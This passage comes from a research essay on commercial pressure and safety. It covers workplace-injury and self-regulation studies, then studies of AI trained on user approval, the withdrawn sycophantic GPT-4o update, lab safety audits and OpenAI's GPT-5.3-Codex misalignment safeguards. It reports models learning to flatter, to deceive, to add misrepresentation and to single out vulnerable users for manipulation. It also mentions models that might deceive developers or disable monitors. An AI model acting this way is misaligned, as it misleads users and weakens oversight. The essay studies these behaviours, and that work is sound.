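Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was weaker in some circumstances. Among the firms under pressure, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong and 4.8 percent lower in states with expensive injury insurance. They were also lower at firms that relied on government contracts, since governments often check a bidder's safety record. In each case, someone outside management imposed consequences for injuries that were large enough for managers to notice before the quarter ended.

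In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied shortages of money, using 43,721 annual workplace records from 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace that appeared more than once with itself in other years, so that permanently dangerous sites could not distort the result. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average. At an average-sized site of 353 workers, this is slightly less than one extra injury a year.

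Debt taken on later had no relation to injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. But a firm's cash and cash flow also had no clear relation to injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each site with itself over time. If money shortages cause injuries, cash and cash flow should have been related to them too.

Researchers looked for events that gave some firms money, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 and 2008 lenders cut back on lending just as some firms had to renew their loans. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

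Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces affected by each event with similar unaffected ones and compared how injury rates changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that injuries per 100 workers fell from 5.0 to 4.5 at the affected workplaces and from 5.0 to 4.8 at the others. The extra money is then estimated to have prevented 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 injuries per 100 workers. This estimate is valid only if injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the extra money.

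| Event | Workplaces affected | Difference in injuries when cash flow changes by about 15 percent of assets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7 percent | Less certain when the matched sites are in the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of firms with large debts falling due | 11.9 percent | Injury rates were already on a different course |
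| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil sites of oil companies | 8.4 percent | Only 19 companies affected |

In all three events, injuries fell when money came in or rose when it ran out. Each event has a different flaw as evidence, so it would be a coincidence if all three were biased in the same direction. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention two older studies that found airlines with higher profit margins were less likely to have serious accidents. These findings are a useful counterweight to worries about a lab's commercial success, because a rich firm can afford precautions that a struggling one would cut.

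Newer studies mostly agree. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse when firms broke their loan terms and creditors pressed them to cut costs. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a 2023 article that found injury rates 10 percent higher at firms targeted by short sellers, who bet on a falling share price, and a 2022 study that found firms released 15 percent more toxic substances when they were close to missing a forecast. But a 2020 study found that worker safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought companies and took them off the stock market. Such buyouts usually add a lot of debt, so relief from quarterly forecasts may sometimes affect safety more than debt does.

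### Promises that nobody enforces

The studies of injuries and emissions tests concern existing legal duties. The best-known evidence on voluntary promises comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and during the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the main trade association of American chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The rules required continual waste reduction but set no target for it, and each company assessed its own progress.

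King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They collected toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. A large plant emits more than a small one, so they estimated what each plant would normally emit as

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

where *s* is the plant's size in employees and the other numbers are estimated separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant scored badly if it emitted much more than E*.

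Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would be unfair to the programme. King and Lenox instead compared how fast each group improved, and in one version of the analysis they also controlled for fixed differences between firms. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. The result does not rule out a benefit, since companies may have joined because they expected trouble, and the programme may have prevented accidents without changing routine emissions.

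King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a smoke screen. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once every company has signed the same principles, a careless one looks much like a careful one. A similar problem could arise if many AI labs publish safety frameworks that look alike on paper.

Companies' climate targets provide a newer test because many had deadlines, so anyone could check whether they were met. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9 percent) failed and 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on their targets, leaving 633 (61 percent) that met them. Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements and set new ones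 for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

A target that disappears is easy to miss, because the company neither announces a new rule nor visibly breaks the old one. The true failure rate is therefore uncertain, somewhere between 9 percent if every firm that went silent met its target and 39 percent if none did. The pandemic also made targets easier to meet that year by reducing many firms' emissions.

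Firms faced almost no penalty for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings afterwards, though they could have missed a small penalty because there were so few failures. Announcing the targets, however, had significantly improved firms' media coverage and ratings. This pattern fits Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency. It also weakens the argument that concern for reputation makes firms keep their word, because a firm's reputation doesn't suffer if nobody notices that it failed.

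Even so, about three-fifths of the firms met their targets with little outside pressure. Some targets may have been easy, and a critic quoted by Columbia News Service calls such commitments "often modest". By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set emissions targets of some kind, according to Lu, Kim and Jiang in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. Rollbacks of net zero targets are the exception, despite political opposition, according to Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025). But most net zero deadlines are many years away, and most of the expensive cuts are still to come.

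### What outside enforcement adds

Responsible Care had almost no means of punishing a member. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the trade association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the programme's requirements, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may penalise one another. They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators regulate themselves with the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

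Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies' promises to police themselves lead to real changes. They examined American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators do not choose at random which sites to watch or threaten, so some of these differences may reflect the sites themselves rather than the enforcement.

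King later reached a slightly different conclusion, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups to discipline their members, and have impartial checks on compliance. The two views are compatible if a general threat keeps members compliant after they join, while a specific threat attracts companies that mainly want to avoid a penalty. Such companies have less reason to continue once the threat has passed.

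The chemical industry eventually tightened its Responsible Care programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business, a federal government report found that King and Lenox's work had directly helped improve Responsible Care. If so, researchers who can measure results independently are themselves a source of outside pressure.

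By these criteria, the White House accord is a mixed case, because the companies accepted outside auditors but signed when a law was possible. California's SB 53 provides penalties but not regular inspections, so it lacks the close monitoring that seems to have mattered most in Short and Toffel's sample.

### Applying the results to AI labs

The emissions tests are most relevant to auditing. Under the accord, each lab chooses its own auditor, much as a New York driver chooses a testing station, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Limiting the number of audit firms might not help. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a station's first competitor had about three times the average effect, so two firms may be enough to create most of the pressure. Their comparison of older and newer cars suggests that making audits hard to manipulate would work better, because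 competition had almost no effect where the emissions test was hard to manipulate. The analogy between emissions tests and AI audits is limited, since an AI audit is a long investigation that other experts may examine, and an auditor that misses a serious danger could lose its whole business.

Competition for users could weaken or improve safety at AI labs. Some customers want fewer refusals, much as drivers want their cars to pass inspection, so competing for them may weaken misuse filters. Businesses that fear leaks or unreliable models want more caution, and competing for them should improve safety. Neither group has much reason to demand that labs protect third parties.

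The evidence on money is harder to apply to the leading AI labs, because they are not poor. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that a company with as much cash as Anthropic would have good safety. However, Anthropic's compute contracts resemble debt, because it must pay whether or not sales are good. Fast growth could also be a danger in itself. Cohn and Wardlaw list it among other possible explanations for high injury rates, since new workers lack experience and existing ones have too much to do.

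Caskey and Ozel's findings became more relevant when Anthropic went public, because analysts will now publish forecasts of its earnings. Voting control lets its co-founders ignore a bad quarter more easily than most executives can, but employees who own shares may still care about the share price.

There are too few leading labs to repeat these studies on them, because one unusual company can change any average. A small group does have some advantages. King and Lenox point out that one or two members may value a common benefit enough to pay more than their share of the cost. Journalists and researchers also watch the leading labs far more closely than they watched most firms with emissions targets, so a lab is less likely to drop a well-known promise unnoticed, though it could still drop a minor one that way.

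Rare harms are harder to study. About one worker in 25 was injured each year in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, so a firm that cut its safety spending would soon see more injuries. Suppose that each of twelve labs has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. The chance of no disaster in five years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. If pressure doubled each lab's risk, that chance would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the labs were coping well with the pressure.

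Researchers can instead study smaller, more frequent failures, such as security incidents or tests that a lab cut short. Such data help only if the smaller failures have the same causes as the large ones. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and was blamed by investigators partly on cost-cutting. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling major accident risks. A lab could make the same mistake if it judged its readiness for a highly dangerous model by how seldom its current chatbot gives a harmful answer.

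## Experiments on training AI to win approval

Experiments on AI training can isolate the effect of pressure better than comparisons of firms, because a researcher can reward a model for pleasing an audience and then compare it with the original. Much of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. Labs do something similar when they train models on users' ratings, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too much.

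### From ratings to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The lab then trains it to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the lab scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the criteria for these scores.

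Users show what they like by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or by choosing between two answers. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how OpenAI used such data. According to passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

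A common way to turn choices into scores is to assume that a user prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. If people choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55 percent of the time, the flattering answer scores about 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation, although 45 percent of users preferred honesty.

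Labs also use A/B tests to compare whole versions of a model. Some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the lab looks at their ratings and how often they come back. The results influence which version the lab releases and builds on, so repeated tests can favour the same traits as training on ratings, even though the tests don't change the model itself.

People usually rate an answer before they know whether it was good. Someone who asks about a business plan can enjoy an answer that praises it and find out a year later that the plan was hopeless. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, approval and honesty are separate tasks, and the lab can measure approval but mostly not honesty.

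In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants and that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, according to a summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a lab that read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

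### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to beat a competitor at writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read two messages and chose one.

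El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model on the messages that most of the audience chose, and the second also trained it to predict what each character thought of the messages. They then used GPT-4o to check the test messages for several kinds of harm. The results for the second method are below. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent means no improvement.

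| Task and harm | Qwen win rate | Qwen messages with the harm, before → after | Llama win rate | Llama messages with the harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
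| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was "at least 78".

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, reflects an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain (a win rate of 56.3 percent), misrepresentation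 rose by 5.7 percent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. The models again became more persuasive. On average, populist rhetoric rose by 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent, while election disinformation did not change. Harmful encouragement fell slightly. Competition for approval seems to encourage exaggeration fairly reliably, while its effect on outright falsehood seems to depend more on the audience. Further training of any kind could also explain some of the change, since El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals and with each other.

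The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. But nobody in the experiment received a product, whereas a real customer who discovers that a watch case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can use outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

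The experiment resembles the situation of a lab's customers more than that of the lab itself, since customers can adapt a model to sell their own goods. Labs can limit how customers adapt their models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job. The researchers found no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media attention.

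### How people rate flattering models

A lab has a commercial reason to tolerate flattery only if people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how much 11 leading models flattered people who asked for personal advice. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Across the tests, the models affirmed people's actions about 50 percent more often than humans did (49 percent in the version published in *Science*; Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

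Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a hypothetical dispute and an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side or opposed them. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced they were right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues concluded that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

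However, the opposing chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked its hostility rather than its honesty. A study needs to include an ordinary assistant for comparison to find out what a lab gains from flattery.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy first but stay respectful, and two others to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly. The ordinary version had no special instructions. On one test of opinions, the objective version agreed with the user 55 percent of the time, the ordinary version 72 percent and the strongly flattering version 90 percent. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their factual answers, their accuracy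 was 82, 60 and 9 percent, respectively.

About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate either flattering version significantly better than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions either, so participants had little direct evidence of which assistant was more useful.

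Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra sycophancy can put people off. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that fewer of them wanted to use it again.

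Although the ordinary chatbot flattered people, it brought the decisions of those with opposite inclinations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would push them further apart.

These experiments suggest that approval rises as an assistant moves from bluntness to moderate flattery, then levels off or falls. A lab that tuned its model only for approval would then stop well short of extreme flattery, but the model would still lose some honesty. The ordinary and objective versions of GPT-5.4-mini differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy under pressure. The size of such gaps depends partly on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) mentions evidence that results change substantially when a user phrases a claim as a question instead of asserting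 it.

### Causes other than user ratings

User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92 percent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose much more, from 82 to 94 percent, in a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

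This evidence suggests that developers' choice of example answers affects sycophancy more than users' preferences do. But the three models learned preferences from fixed datasets, not from ongoing ratings by users of a commercial product. The study therefore shows that a lab can produce a sycophantic model without such ratings, but it doesn't show how much worse heavy use of them makes the sycophancy.

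A company could also have a strategic reason to flatter. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, with users who cannot tell how reliable it is in their own field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check at a constant rate, the company does best by exaggerating away from those beliefs. The paper found no pattern of checking that made truthful answers the best policy. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a lab could stop using thumbs-up data and still have an incentive to flatter.

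### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

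Giving approval more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. In an example with invented figures, an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30 percent of the total and accuracy for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.81 to 0.76. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The accuracy and approval scores are the same in both cases, so a lab that looked at each signal separately could miss the change.

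The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the good results from the automated tests and the user trial, and it launched the update.

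Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Schechner and colleagues report, in a passage ziyunli quotes, that some staff had warned earlier that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe.

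After the release, users complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, on 2 May, it admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call".

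In the second account OpenAI also made a small stopping commitment, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the explanation but thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

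As Fortune pointed out at the time, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already told the assistant not to flatter users. OpenAI did not rewrite or reinterpret this rule, but it released a model that broke it, apparently without realising how badly, because nobody had turned the rule into a test. This fits the prediction that a promise fails when there is no working routine behind it. A lab could have built a test for sycophancy, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

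### Usage targets after the withdrawal

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used product less honest. It is weaker evidence that a lab will knowingly accept this, because OpenAI started to withdraw the update within four days. Some of the company's later decisions support that conclusion, and others weaken it.

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because doing so would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In this case the company knowingly accepted some sycophancy, at least for a time, in exchange for a more capable model.

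In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and, according to outside researchers, better at recognising mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

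In December, as Google's models gained ground, Altman declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that he asked staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher usage such data brings. A person who had worked on GPT-4o called the increase in daily users a "'wow' bump", according to a copy of the report on Magzter.

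OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told The New York Times that the company looks at whether users return, since returning shows they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI responded to the December reports by pointing to a statement by Turley, quoted in Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), that it would make ChatGPT more capable and "even more intuitive and personal" while continuing to grow.

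A usage target does not prove that a lab has lowered its standards, since people also return to a chatbot that gives them better answers. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Soon afterwards it announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from people attached to the model. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026), so the decision probably cost little revenue.

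### Whether the market corrects flattery

Flattery can also make a product worse, which gives a lab a commercial reason to remove it. A programmer whose faulty code is praised will soon find the fault, and a business that relies on a model's analysis loses money if the analysis only confirms what its managers already think. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed flattery and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Many users in the study thought companies flattered them deliberately to keep them engaged, and this belief could damage trust.

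Some evidence suggests that such pressures work. Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the April update faster than any regulator could have acted. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. We would expect such a trend if competition rewarded ever more flattery.

A stable level of flattery can still be harmful. The April update's flattery was so exaggerated that people joked about it, but the milder flattery in the restored version stayed in use, and some users missed it when GPT-5 arrived. Naveed and Fain's participants also gave their lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction to the assistant that best resisted pressure to change correct answers. Commercial feedback seems to correct flattery that users notice and dislike, but it gives a lab little reason to remove flattery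 they enjoy.

Training AI to win users' approval works least well for the people most at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some of the people might have become ill anyway. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, which is too small a share to change an average rating much.

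A lab also cannot count on people in difficulty to leave. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the participants who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Their heavy use may have been a result of their problems rather than a cause, but a count of daily users would not distinguish them from satisfied customers.

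## Audits of what the labs promised and did

Outsiders can compare what a lab has promised with what it publishes about each model, though they cannot observe training or launch decisions directly. Researchers and campaign groups have used this comparison to score many companies at once and to track individual promises through individual releases. None had the inside access that a company's own auditor would have.

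### Three scoring exercises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitment to study AI's risks to society, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored a point on a question only if its own publications showed that the answer was yes.

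The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may have security reasons for not describing its defences, and that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some companies hardly build models of their own. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, did not disclose what it did, or had little to protect.

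In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include stating the greatest risk the company will accept, naming an executive responsible for risk and involving internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the best framework earned about a third of the total marks. A company that copied the best current practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the difficulty of the test does not fully explain the low scores.

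The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more, including harm to users, whistleblower protections and lobbying. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Most of the indicators stay the same between editions, so readers can follow changes. Since the previous winter, Meta had risen from a D to a D+ and xAI had fallen from a D to an F.

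| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | Index of safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 16 companies | 12 companies | 9 companies |
| Criteria | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators without fixed weights |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Text of the frameworks | Public sources and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Scorers | The researchers | The researchers | Seven outside experts |
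| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle score | 53% (average) | 18% (median) | D− (median) |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

A company's score depends heavily on what the scorers chose to assess. Meta got at least 60 percent on the White House commitments but only a D+ in the index, where reviewers also considered its record on children's safety and its treatment of dissenting employees. SaferAI and the index both rate Anthropic's framework the best, but their ratings are not fully independent because the index used SaferAI's criteria for frameworks and some of its evidence.

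### Promises to pause and escape clauses

One of the index's main findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced its promise with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. For the other three labs, the index relies on the judgement of one of its seven reviewers.

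That reviewer objected that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. This weakens the framework, but OpenAI must still "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of Critical self-improvement would be AI that lets OpenAI achieve a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The index's findings include neither the old nor the new wording of Google DeepMind's and Meta's commitments, so it is hard to judge how much either lab gave up.

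Escape clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards when a competitor does can spread one lab's decision to the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose that each of four labs has an independent 10 percent chance of lowering its safeguards in a given year for its own reasons. A lab that doesn't respond to the others has a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards. If every lab lowers its safeguards whenever another does, that chance falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

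Four of the nine companies in the index have no published framework, so a clause that applied whenever any competitor lacked similar rules would already apply. A clause that applied only after a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without safeguards would be much narrower, and outsiders could check whether it applied.

xAI (2025) gave itself a different kind of exception in its Risk Management Framework. It could release a model that did badly on a safety benchmark if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. This exception does not depend on competitors at all, and xAI would be the judge of the benefits, so in practice it could apply to almost any model.

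The labs' public support for a pause also depends on what others do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

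The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks individual promises made by AI labs. In February 2025 it reported that most of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments had not fully kept them, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It has since recorded more specific disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes these disputes and the companies' replies.

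One audit concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level. For models treated as High, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding its abilities. A model that is good at hacking might also be able to disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

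The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

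The framework mentions long-range autonomy in the table column that explains the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards doesn't make it a condition. The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI's has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long would have more difficulty escaping control.

OpenAI's reading also has a practical problem, because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied instead on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed the model was High in cybersecurity when it was unsure, but it did not make the same cautious assumption about autonomy when it was unsure how to measure it.

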